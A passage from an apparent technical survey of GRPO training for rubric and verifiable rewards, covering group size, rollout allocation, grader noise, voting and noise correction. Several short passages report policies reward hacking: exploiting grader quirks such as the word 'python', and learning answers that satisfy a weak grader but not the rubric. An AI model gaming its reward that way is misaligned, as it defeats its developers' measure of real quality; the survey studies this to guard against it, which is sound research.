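Most of the loss on hard prompts comes from dividing by the group's standard deviation. Without that division, the average update is (G − 1)/G of the large-group update at every success rate. Groups whose rollouts all get the same reward still produce no update and are just as common, but larger updates from the mixed groups make up for them. The only drawback is higher variance, which the budget formula already includes.

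Suppose one of 32 attempts at a hard prompt succeeds. In a single group of 32, standard GRPO multiplies the difference between right and wrong answers by 0.17. If the same attempts form four groups of eight, the multiplier is 0.33 in the group with the success and zero in the other three, an average of 0.08. The single group gives the success about twice as much influence. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the multiplier is 0.030 for the single group and averages 0.027 for the four groups, so the grouping hardly matters.

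Silent groups are common in practice. Bay and Yearick applied their formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for Llama-3.1-8B. The formula predicts that 59% of groups are silent with 4 rollouts, 44% with 8, 23% with 32 and 17% with 64. When Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with 8 rollouts per prompt, at least 40% of the rollouts contributed nothing to the gradient throughout the run. By step 1,000 the share was about 80%, mainly because the policy had learned to solve many of the problems every time.

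### Why rubrics need a different argument

Exact ties are much rarer with rubrics. A rubric of ten equally weighted criteria allows eleven different rewards. If each rollout meets each criterion independently with probability 0.9, all eight rollouts in a group tie less than 0.1% of the time. At 0.99 they tie 45% of the time, so tied groups could still become common late in training. Real answers probably tie more often than in this calculation, because the policy meets some criteria nearly always and others almost never. But grader noise breaks ties even between equally good answers, and standard GRPO then turns those random differences into full-sized updates.

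With a rubric, a group's rewards can vary even when every rollout gets the same result on a particular criterion, and the policy then learns nothing about that criterion from the group. This happened in the chest-pain example, where all four rollouts avoided unsafe medication instructions. If the policy meets a criterion only 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight will contain no answer that meets it.

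This harms training less than a group with identical rewards does when answers are graded only right or wrong. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the gradient before division by the standard deviation is the sum of a separate gradient for each criterion. A group of eight shrinks each of these by only an eighth on average, though it makes the gradient for a rare criterion noisy. Dividing by the standard deviation also does less harm, because the other criteria usually account for most of the spread in rewards. Partial credit helps too, because the policy can learn from an answer that meets six of ten criteria instead of five before it has produced one that meets all ten.

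The main argument for large groups in rubric training is therefore that they reduce variance, which the budget formula accounts for. The formula is less complete when one criterion has most of the weight, or when the policy already meets nearly all the criteria.

*Prism-GRPO* (2026) provides related evidence from robot control, where it uses a quality score to tell rollouts apart when all those in a group succeed or all fail. With 512 rollouts per update, the score helped most in groups of 8, less in groups of 16 and hardly at all in groups of 32. A finer score and a larger group seem to be partial substitutes, and a rubric already provides a finer score.

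### Larger groups or more prompts

Every added rollout needs a rubric pass, which experiments in mathematics don't require. If grading a rollout takes 0.3 times as much compute as generating it, the compute for 32 ungraded rollouts covers about 25 graded ones. At a ratio of 2.4, it covers only about 9. Added rollouts need the same grading compute whether they go into larger groups, more prompts or more steps, although new prompts also need new rubrics. Larger groups and more prompts increase the number of verdicts per step, while more steps spread the verdicts over a longer run.

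The error formula that Zhou and colleagues derive for a step with P prompts separates the effects of prompts and group size:

c₁/P + c₂/(PG) + c₃/(PG²)

The constant c₁ measures how much the true gradient differs between prompts, c₂ the variation between rollouts, and c₃ the error from using the group's own mean as the baseline. If the total number of rollouts PG is fixed, the c₂ term doesn't change with group size. A step with 256 rollouts averages out rollout variation equally well in groups of 8 or 32. Larger groups only improve the baseline, and they leave fewer prompts to average over. The best group size is √(c₃/c₁), which doesn't depend on the total number of rollouts.

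Grader noise makes the best group somewhat larger. With the approximations behind the budget formula, the best size is

G* = 1 + √(U(S + N/m)/T)

where T is again the variance of the true gradient between prompts. If noise makes up half of the reward variance, G* − 1 is 41% larger than it would be with a noise-free grader.

Zhou and colleagues tested group sizes from 4 to 128 with 1,024 rollouts per step. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, groups of 32 did best at every checkpoint except the first. The researchers ran each setting five times, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. On the harder MATH problems, the best size was 64 with 1,024 or 2,048 rollouts per step and 128 with 4,096. They ran each MATH setting only once, and all 18 accuracies were between 74.9% and 78.2%, so the shift from 64 to 128 could be due to chance.

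### When the number of steps can change too

Cheng and colleagues ran the largest study of how to divide rollouts between group size, prompts and steps, using about 120,000 Nvidia H200 GPU-hours. They mainly trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems with exact marks as rewards. At the start, the model solved problems in the easy set 30–60% of the time and problems in the hard set at most 6% of the time. The experiments covered 32 to 1,024 prompts per step and groups of 8 to 2,048 rollouts, with a limit on total rollouts per step. They scaled the learning rate with the square root of total rollouts per step so that updates would not be too small for larger batches.

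With 32 prompts per step, runs with small groups improved fastest at first but then leveled off. On the easy set, the best group size rose with the total budget until it reached about 512, and larger groups, up to 2,048, did no better. The hard set showed the same trend, but the best size stopped rising sooner, and groups of 512 ended with lower rewards than smaller ones.

The number of prompts mattered less than group size. Validation rewards varied by 9.2% with group size and 1.9% with the number of prompts on the easy set, and by 3.1% and 2.2% on the hard set. When Cheng and colleagues fixed the total number of rollouts per step on the easy set, short runs did best with more prompts and long runs did best with larger groups. The hard set showed no such clear pattern.

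Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, also found that the best group size rises with the compute budget. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics with groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 rollouts. When they fixed the number of training questions instead of compute, groups of 32 did best.

This disagrees with the constant optimum that Zhou and colleagues derive. It also disagrees with a simple theory that Cheng and colleagues set out for training on a single problem. There the remaining error after t steps has the form

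A/(Gt) + B/t

Larger groups shrink only the first part, while more steps shrink both, so more steps should always be the better choice if problems don't interfere with one another. Cheng and colleagues suggest that in real training they do, so an update that helps with one problem can undo progress on another. In their easy set, with equal compute, groups of 8 left some problems with success rates close to zero at the end of training, while groups of 128 produced more even progress. Rubric training also covers many prompts at once, so longer runs seem likely to benefit from larger groups there too.

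A group size of 512 is not a safe default for rubric-based training, though. Some of its benefit probably came from avoiding silent groups, which are less of a problem with rubrics. With 32 prompts and ten criteria, groups of 512 would also need 163,840 grader calls per step, 64 times as many as the original worked example. The best size also depended on the data and model. It fell to 256 when Cheng and colleagues cut the easy set to 500 problems, and two other models stopped improving or got worse on easy problems with groups of 128.

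Larger groups also helped most with getting all four attempts right on the easy set, but with getting at least one right on the hard set. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found a similar effect when it raised the group size from 4 to 16 over 8,000 updates. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 46.5% to 46.9%, while the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts rose from 73.2% to 75.1%. This fits the idea that large groups find rare correct answers, but the result comes from one training seed, and the larger groups used about four times as many rollouts. For a product that gives each user one answer, a gain of 0.4 points would hardly justify the extra compute.

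### Content moderation with a rubric grader

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* is closer to rubric training because its full reward includes a rubric score for the reasoning, weighted equally with scores for the correct label, the output format and the length of the reasoning.

Increasing the number of rollouts from 8 to 128 affected the two tasks mentioned earlier differently. On one, the score had nearly leveled off at 0.63 by 32 rollouts. On the other, it barely changed between 8 and 16 rollouts, and most of the rise came between 32 and 64.

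Some of the jump on that other task may come from larger batches rather than larger groups, since the study doesn't report whether it used fewer prompts to keep the total constant. In a separate test on the same task, raising the batch size from 128 to 1,024 increased recall at 90% precision (the share of violations caught when nine in ten flags are correct) from 0.18 to 0.81.

Grader capacity limits group size most when the grader has to check several criteria in parallel. On the task where gains leveled off early, groups of 32 achieved nearly all of the gain with a quarter of the verdicts that groups of 128 need.

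### Giving some prompts more rollouts

All of these experiments give every prompt the same number of rollouts. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes VIP, which divides a fixed total unevenly among prompts.

Before each step, VIP predicts the policy's success rate on every prompt in the batch. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that here assumes similar prompts have similar success rates. To measure similarity, it converts each prompt into a list of numbers (an embedding) and calculates the distances between these embeddings.

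VIP then converts each predicted success rate p into an expected gradient variance. When rewards are +1 or −1 and GRPO compares each rollout with the mean of the others, the variance for a prompt with n rollouts is

4σ²p(1 − p)/(n − 1)

Here σ² is the variance in the length of a rollout's gradient, which VIP assumes to be the same for all prompts. The method chooses the values of n that minimize the total variance, with a minimum of at least three rollouts per prompt and a chosen maximum. Between these limits the solution is

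n = 1 + k√(p(1 − p))

where k makes the total match the budget. The program rounds these values down and gives each leftover rollout to the prompt whose variance it would reduce most.

When VIP splits 32 rollouts among four prompts with success rates of 50%, 20%, 5% and 95%, it assigns them 11, 9, 6 and 6. After the rollouts, the observed success rates replace the predictions for those prompts. The Gaussian process also adjusts its predictions for similar prompts outside the batch.

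Nguyen and colleagues trained three models on mathematics problems, with an average of 8 or 16 rollouts per prompt, and tested them on two years of the AIME competition. Most scores improved with VIP, which added about 1% to the training time. In one of the largest gains, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on the 2024 problems rose from 3.4% to 9.7%. Some scores fell. For example, a 7-billion-parameter model's chance of solving a 2025 problem at least once in 32 attempts dropped from 45% to 34%. Each test has only 30 problems, so individual changes of this size are weak evidence.

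The knapsack method of Li and colleagues has a different aim. It values n rollouts on a prompt at

(1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ) × p(1 − p)²

which is the chance of a mixed group multiplied by an estimate of how much one update would raise the success rate. It takes p from the previous pass through the data. VIP gives hard prompts few rollouts because their rewards vary little, whereas the knapsack method can give them many, up to 93 in one run, because it tries to find the rare success. At the same total number of rollouts, average scores were 1.9 to 3.8 points higher than with ordinary GRPO on four models. In another test with half as many rollouts, the score rose from 39.8 to 45.5.

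### How grader noise misleads these rules

Both methods used exact rewards, and Nguyen and colleagues leave noisy rewards to future work. With a noisy grader, a rule based on the variance of the observed rewards would have the same problem as the *RAGEN-2* filter, because noise adds to that variance too.

Suppose two prompts share 16 rollouts. On the first, the long-run rewards have a standard deviation of 0.05, and on the second all the answers are equally good. If two passes of the grader agree on 90% of verdicts for ten criteria, the observed standard deviations are 0.087 and 0.071. A version of VIP that used these values would assign about 9 rollouts to the first prompt and 7 to the second. If it used only the signal variance, it would assign 13 to the first and the minimum of 3 to the second. Leaving the second prompt out would save compute and remove the noise it adds to the update,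 which the 7 rollouts only reduce.

Rules designed to find rare successes could do worse, because a large group is as likely to include rare grader mistakes as equally rare correct answers. If the policy never solves a prompt and the grader wrongly passes 5% of answers at random, the knapsack method would treat the prompt as hard but solvable and might give it a large group. A group of 8 contains at least one false success 34% of the time, and a group of 32 does so 81% of the time. If there is only one false success, standard GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65 in the smaller group and 5.57 in the larger one.

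Methods that decide when to stop sampling are also vulnerable to grading errors. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) uses only rollout outcomes to gather enough mixed groups for each update, and one wrong verdict can make a silent group look mixed. *C-GRPO* (2026) stops sampling a prompt when a calibrated threshold indicates that the group is large enough, which cut training rollouts by 49–70% at the same accuracy on mathematics, science and programming tests. A noisy rubric grader could make such a threshold unreliable. Stopping rules also need verdicts before they can request more rollouts, so slow grading would reduce the time they save.

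A second rubric pass on some groups would make the allocation more reliable. If the random errors in the two passes are independent, the covariance between the two sets of rewards estimates the signal variance S without including the noise variance. A single group of eight rollouts would give only a rough estimate, so it would be better to pool estimates over similar prompts, much as VIP already does for success rates.

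## How much reward noise training tolerates

Extra grader samples are worth the compute only if noisy rewards make the trained policy worse. Noise may slow training, so that the policy needs more steps to reach the same quality, or it may leave the policy at a lower quality that further training doesn't improve. More compute of any kind can make up for slower training, but raising the final quality requires a more accurate reward. The two effects are hard to tell apart in a run that stops after a fixed number of steps, because the policy scores lower in both cases.

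Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where a program can supply the correct reward. Researchers corrupt that reward, train on the corrupted version, and test the policy against the correct one. They call whatever marks the answer, program or model, a "verifier".

### How error rates set the speed and direction of learning

*Rate or Fate?* analyzes right-or-wrong rewards using two rates. The true-positive rate is the chance that a correct answer earns the reward, and the false-positive rate is the chance that a wrong answer does. Their difference is

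J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

A perfect grader has a J of 1. Verdicts unrelated to the truth give a J of 0, and a grader that rewards wrong answers more often than correct ones has a negative J.

On average, a correct answer earns J more reward than a wrong one. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the noisy rewards, σ, which makes the gap in advantage J/σ. If x is the policy's chance of answering a prompt wrongly and η is the learning rate, x changes during training at the rate

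dx/dt = −η × (J/σ) × x²(1 − x)²

This equation averages over the randomness in which answers the policy samples, and in this simple form it groups all wrong answers to a prompt together. If J is positive, the share of wrong answers falls toward 0% however noisy the grader is, and if J is negative, it rises toward 100%. With J at 0.5, the policy needs about twice as many steps to follow the same path as it would with J at 1.

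The delay gets longer near the end of training. Once nearly all answers are correct, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards normally boosts the updates, but a grader that sometimes rejects correct answers keeps the standard deviation high and removes this boost. The error rate then falls in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t², where t is the number of steps. By these formulas, a grader that is wrong 20% of the time in both directions needs about 3.3 times as many steps as a perfect one to bring the policy's error rate down to 1%, and about 10.5 times as many to reach 0.1%. A delay that long is hard to distinguish from a worse final error rate.

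A penalty for drifting from the reference policy changes the result, because training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that this balance point is strictly worse with noise than without it. However, at the penalty weight of 0.01 used in their experiments, their formula puts both balance points extremely close to 100% accuracy, so the theorem probably explains little of the loss in their runs.

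*Rate or Fate?* tested the role of J by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Python problems for 1,410 steps, with 8 rollouts per prompt and no penalty. The table gives averages over five runs per setting.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Problems solved | Change from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
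| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

For a fixed number of steps, the gain is roughly proportional to J. The gain differs between the two settings with a J of 0.3, in the direction the equation predicts. On a prompt that the policy solves 13% of the time, σ is about 0.19 when the grader rejects 70% of correct answers and 0.44 when it accepts 70% of wrong ones, so learning should start about 2.3 times as fast in the first case. Accuracy rose throughout the runs with positive J, so it is unclear whether they would all have reached the same end point.

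### Small losses from random flips

The most favorable results for noisy rewards come from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained several models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, mainly Qwen3 8B, on 374 short Python problems with 16 rollouts per prompt. Each problem has three tests, and the reward is the share of them that a program passes, much like a rubric with three equally weighted criteria.

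The main experiment flipped every test result for every rollout in a group with a set probability, with a new random draw each time the prompt came up. The table gives the average reward of Qwen3 8B on 90 held-out problems at two fixed points late in training. Before training, the model scored 0.487.

| Chance of flipping the group | Reward | Difference from no noise, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
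| 0% | 0.890 | |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 (runs varied widely) |

The policy can still learn when noise sometimes flips all the rewards in a group. Each reward r becomes 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage but leaves its size unchanged. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is (1 − 2f) times the correct one. At a flip rate of 20%, the average update is 60% as large as it would be without noise and has the same direction.

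A language-model grader, by contrast, may misjudge one answer, or one criterion of one answer, while grading the others correctly. Plesner and colleagues also tested flips of this kind at a rate of 10%. The table gives the reward at the last common checkpoint.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results in the group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, for every rollout in the group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
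| All results of one rollout | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Nothing: each result flips separately | 0.852 | 0.864 |

The last two kinds of noise lowered the reward by 2 to 5 points, while flipping whole groups at the same rate did not visibly lower it. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

Silent groups, whose rewards are all equal, are probably part of the reason. When all 16 programs pass all their tests, the group stays silent even if all its rewards are flipped together. If each rollout instead has its own 10% chance of a flip, the rewards stay equal only 19% of the time. If each test result has that chance, they stay equal less than 1% of the time. When the rewards differ, GRPO turns the errors into full-sized updates. Groups that pass every test must be common late in training, because the policy ends up passing most tests. For a rubric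 grader, the relevant figure is therefore the loss of several points at 10%, not the loss of less than a point at 20%.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 grader, the policy's reward on the real tests peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the grader kept rising. Both graders ran at temperature zero, so sampling them again would have produced nearly the same grades. Each result comes from a single run, and the two graders may differ in more than accuracy.

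They don't claim a safe level of noise, and their flips did not include errors that recur every time. They also left the reward's 0.25 penalty for answers without a code block uncorrupted, so the policy could learn to format its answers correctly even when half the groups were flipped. This may account for some of the improvement. In a single comparison on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the best score was 0.600 without noise and 0.603 with 30% of groups flipped, which is consistent with the main experiment.

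### Larger losses from labels that stay wrong

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Zhu and Kang started from a surprising result in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025). A mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, was trained on answer keys that were supposedly all wrong, and it came within 5% of the same model trained on correct keys.

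Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers by hand and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checking program failed to recognize the listed answer when it was written in another form. They then had GPT-5 Pro list the valid answers to every problem, compared each "wrong" answer with that list using a program and a second model, and inspected samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the data.

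On MATH-500, a standard set of problems, the model trained on the remaining 12,769 problems scored 9.0 points lower than one trained with correct keys. On two sets of competition problems, it scored 8.5 to 10.0 points lower. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. Smaller shares of wrong keys did less harm, but accuracy was already 1.5 points lower with 10% of the keys wrong, and the loss grew steadily as the share increased. With half the keys wrong, five variants of GRPO, including Dr. GRPO and DAPO, scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below standard GRPO with correct keys.

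The wrong keys in this experiment came from the model's own mistakes, so the model could easily produce them again. Its average reward was 149% higher than with correct keys. Zhu and Kang describe this as a loop in which training rewards the model for errors it already tends to make, and the model stops exploring other answers.

J helps explain why wrong answer keys do lasting damage. On a prompt with a wrong key, a correct answer never earns the reward and a wrong answer that matches the key always does, so J is negative whenever the policy sometimes gives that wrong answer. Random flips at a rate of 10% give every prompt a J of 0.8, whereas wrong keys at the same rate give nine prompts in ten a J of 1 and the tenth a negative J. The key is wrong every time that tenth prompt comes up, so more training steps only reinforce the wrong answer.

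Real annotation errors did similar harm. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a data set for turning questions into database queries, and corrected mistakes in 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors and found that separating the kinds of error resolves most of the apparent conflict. Random errors mostly slow learning, though with a fixed budget they also lower the final score. Errors that depend on the answer or the prompt can change what the policy ends up learning. By this account, the findings of Plesner and colleagues and of Zhu and Kang are both correct for the noise each tested.

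The worst errors are those the policy can learn to trigger. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested these with a checker that accepted wrong answers if they contained a chosen feature. In Gupta and Joshi's summary, training that rewarded every answer containing the word "python" ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for normal training. Training that rewarded answers opening with "Certainly" ended at 64.3%.

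The result depends on how reliably the feature earns the reward. When the "python" rule worked only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy stopped exploiting the rule, since a correct answer earned the reward every time, and training was close to normal.

Majority voting could bring back a collapse that the grader's randomness had prevented. If a grader accepts a certain trick 80% of the time, a majority of five samples accepts it 94% of the time, and setting the temperature to zero has a similar effect. Averaging the verdicts leaves the trick's expected reward at 0.8, which seems safer.

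The choice of policy also matters. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the noise should only have slowed training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B even gained 21.4 points from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones, while models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about why. The Qwen model may have seen the test problems before, or clipping may have strengthened behaviors it already had. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, so the literature may make training look more tolerant of noise than it is.

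Differences in training method explain some of the remaining spread. El Mansouri and colleagues found that randomly flipping rewards reduced accuracy substantially, but most of their runs did not clip the updates. In a 50-step test with a small Llama model, where the grader accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 30% of correct ones, accuracy was 47.0% without clipping and 53.8% with standard clipping.

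### From right-or-wrong checks to rubrics

Applying these results to rubrics requires several assumptions, including that averaging over many criteria makes random errors less important. This may not hold, because averaging can shrink the differences between answers along with the noise. Suppose a policy meets each of ten equally weighted criteria half the time, independently of the others, and the grader flips 20% of its verdicts at random. Averaging then divides both the noise variance and the signal variance by ten, so the reliability is 36%, the same as for a single criterion.

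Averaging helps when good answers tend to do well on many criteria. With a correlation of 0.3 between criteria, the reliability in this example rises to 68%. Unit tests are an extreme case, because a correct program passes all of them. The experiments by Plesner and colleagues may therefore overstate how well rubric training works at the same flip rate.

Another assumption is that the answers in a group differ as much as right and wrong answers do, which may not hold late in training. If the correct rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 0.05, or half a criterion, flipping 20% of verdicts lowers reliability to about 5%.

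Real rubric graders, however, seem to make far fewer random errors than this. If 20% of verdicts were flipped at random, two calls would disagree 32% of the time, but the repeatability checks on yes-or-no criteria found disagreement of 1% to 2%. At that level, random noise should delay training only briefly unless the answers are nearly equal in quality.

Systematic errors are a larger risk than random ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a weak grader accepted 10.3% of unmet criteria and rejected 6.8% of met ones on medical rubrics, measured against a panel of stronger models. On science rubrics the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. These rates give a J of 0.83 and 0.76, at which learning would be nearly normal if the errors were random. But during training on the medical rubrics, the share of newly credited criteria that the grader had credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%, as the policy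 increasingly found answers that satisfied the grader but not the rubric. There was no such trend with a strong grader.

Their review also includes a study in which training with graders that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than it started, while training with graders that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If error rates are equal in both directions, 81% accuracy gives a J of about 0.6, and random errors at that rate should have allowed steady learning. Those graders probably made errors the policy could exploit.

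### What three votes are worth

Even when all the errors are random, the compute spent on voting could be used for something else. Suppose a grader marks each answer as right or wrong and flips 20% of its verdicts at random, and the policy answers correctly half the time. Then J is 0.6. The reliability of one verdict is J², or 0.36, because noisy and correct rewards have the same total variance when half the answers are correct.

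A majority of three votes is wrong 10.4% of the time, which raises J to 0.79 and J² to about 0.63, 1.74 times its value with a single vote. Three votes per rollout therefore help about as much as 1.74 times as many rollouts with one vote each. Averaging the three verdicts instead of taking the majority gives almost the same reliability.

If a verdict takes as much compute as a rollout, an answer takes 2 units with one vote and 4 with three. The same compute then yields twice as many answers with one vote each, which outweighs the 1.74-fold gain from three votes. If a verdict takes a tenth as much compute as a rollout, an answer takes 1.1 units with one vote and 1.3 with three, a ratio of only 1.18, so three votes are clearly better. The two options are equally good when a verdict takes about 0.59 times as much compute as a rollout.

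This break-even point falls quickly as the grader becomes more consistent.

| Verdicts flipped at random | How often two calls disagree | Gain in J² from three votes | Three votes beat one if the price ratio is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | 2.02-fold | 1.03 |
| 20% | 32% | 1.74-fold | 0.59 |
| 10% | 18% | 1.39-fold | 0.24 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 1.20-fold | 0.11 |
| 1% | 2% | 1.04-fold | 0.02 |

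The last row is closest to the measured repeatability of rubric graders. In that row, three votes would be a poor use of compute if a grader sample takes 0.3 times as much compute as a rollout. The table assumes a single verdict per answer and a policy that succeeds half the time. The thresholds are higher when the answers differ less.

A J of 0.5 requires four times as many rollouts, or 1/J². This is consistent with *Rate or Fate?*, where the same J doubles the number of steps. The equation there ignores the random scatter of each update. Twice as many steps move the policy equally far on average, but each step also needs twice as many rollouts to keep the accumulated scatter the same.

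### Correcting for known error rates

El Mansouri and colleagues use the error rates themselves to correct the reward, so that every rollout still needs only one verdict. Their method replaces the reward r, which is 0 or 1, with

r̂ = (r − false-positive rate) / J

On average, r̂ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The method assumes that J is positive and that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. The experiments use one pair of rates for all prompts.

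They estimated the grader's error rates by setting aside 20% of the training data, altering half of the correct answers to make them wrong, and counting the grader's mistakes. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this used 1,494 examples. One grader, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of correct ones.

With this grader and Dr. GRPO, the correction raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 52.5% to 59.2% and that of a small Qwen model from 70.9% to 73.2%. On programming problems, with another grader that accepted 53% of wrong answers, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

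It is unclear why the correction helps this much. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the false-positive rate from the formula and leaves every advantage multiplied by 1/J. If all prompts share one pair of rates, this factor is the same for every prompt, about 1.7 for AceMath. The correction then can't change which answers the update favors or remove any randomness. It only increases the reward's weight relative to the penalty for drifting, and perhaps makes the steps larger. The natural comparison would be an uncorrected run with a larger reward scale, but the published runs compare only corrected and uncorrected rewards at the same learning rate.

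With artificial noise, the corrected Llama model reached 71.0%, compared with 65.7% with correct rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization. A better-tuned update size would explain the result equally well.

Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the correction, so El Mansouri and colleagues also replace it with an estimate of its noise-free value. This raised the Qwen model's accuracy from 76.5% to 79.1% with one grader and from 72.4% to 75.2% with AceMath. They also tested the correction with the ordinary standard deviation. This should have left training unchanged, but accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one grader and rose by 0.8 with the other. Differences of this size between equivalent methods suggest that gains of two or three points could be due to chance.

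For rubrics, the correction could be more useful if each criterion had its own error rates. A criterion with a J of 0.5 contributes only half its intended weight to the average difference between answers. Dividing its verdicts by 0.5 would restore that weight but also double the criterion's random noise, so repeated samples would become more valuable for it.

The assumption about errors still limits the method. Zhu and Kang tested a related correction on their incorrect answer keys using the true error rates, but it did not recover the lost accuracy. An error rate measures how often a grader is wrong, but does not identify which answers it gets wrong.

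## Choosing which verdicts to sample again

Every budget split so far has repeated either the whole rubric or none of it. A minority of close calls causes most of a grader's instability, so most of the compute in a second rubric pass goes to verdicts that would not change.

Let pⱼ be the chance that the grader marks criterion j as met on a given answer. If errors on different criteria are independent, one verdict on that criterion adds

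(wⱼ/W)² × pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

to the noise variance of the reward, where W is the rubric's total weight. A criterion with three times the weight of another adds nine times as much noise at the same p. Taking nⱼ samples divides the criterion's share by nⱼ, so one further sample lowers it by roughly (wⱼ/W)²pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/nⱼ². The best allocation makes this gain equal for all criteria, since otherwise moving a call from one criterion to another would help. At equal call prices, that gives

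nⱼ ∝ wⱼ√(pⱼ(1 − pⱼ))

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. In *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) extend it to graders with different prices by also dividing the number of samples by the square root of the price. They also show that minimizing the total squared error over a set of scores requires samples in proportion to the standard deviation, while minimizing the largest single error requires samples in proportion to the variance. A reward adds its verdicts together, so the standard deviation rule applies here.

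### One wavering criterion

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria. One carries half the total weight, and the grader marks it as met 80% of the time. The other nine share the remaining weight equally, and two grader calls agree on them 98.3% of the time, as in the step-wise study by Xie and colleagues.

| Calls per answer | How the grader uses them | Noise variance | Noise standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
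| 10 | Every criterion once | 0.0402 | 0.20 |
| 11 | Heavy criterion twice, others once | 0.0202 | 0.14 |
| 20 | Every criterion twice | 0.0201 | 0.14 |
| 20 | Heavy criterion 11 times, others once | 0.0039 | 0.06 |
| 110 | Every criterion 11 times | 0.0037 | 0.06 |

The heavily weighted criterion causes 99% of the noise, so one extra grader call on it reduces the noise almost as much as ten extra calls spread over the rubric.

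This changes the budget calculation considerably. With a signal standard deviation of 0.15 and a price ratio of 0.3, the best whole-rubric choice is two passes, which lowers the gradient variance by 16% at equal compute. Sampling only the heavy criterion, nine times, lowers it by 49%. (This assumes one call per criterion. If the grader normally returns the whole rubric in one reply, a separate call for one criterion has to read the answer again and costs more than a tenth of a pass.)

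The example is deliberately extreme. If ten criteria have equal weights and are equally unstable, equal repetition is already the best allocation.

### Finding the unstable criteria

Nobody knows p in advance. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) therefore sample every item equally at first, estimate the variances, and then give each new call to the item with the highest ratio of estimated variance to samples taken. They tested the method on 1,000 answers by replaying stored ratings from two small graders. With 50,000 calls, its worst error was about the same as that of equal allocation with 100,000 calls, though it was lower in four of the eight combinations of grader and attribute and higher in the other four.

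However, the initial phase alone took 20,164 calls, or about 20 per answer. That may suit an evaluation that needs very precise scores, but training rarely has the compute to sample a verdict 20 times just to find out whether it needs more samples. Two or three samples give little information about a single verdict. If p is 0.9, two calls agree 82% of the time, so most such verdicts would look stable.

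Earlier training steps often can't help with this choice either. In the runs by Yazdani and colleagues, the Medical and Science checkpoints chosen for the main 4-billion-parameter policy came from steps 110 to 150. At 32 prompts per step, the runs had not yet used all 5,000 prompts, so no rubric had come up twice.

Their repeated grading suggests a substitute, the share of rollouts that meet a criterion. GPT-5.5 produced each verdict in a sample three times, and two calls disagreed 5.1% of the time on average over three data sets. Disagreement rose to 11.1% on criteria that between 10% and 90% of rollouts met. In a larger sample that covered more policies and a fourth data set, all three verdicts matched 96.2% of the time, which implies that two calls disagreed about 2.5% of the time. These rates are somewhat higher than those in the earlier checks on yes-or-no criteria.

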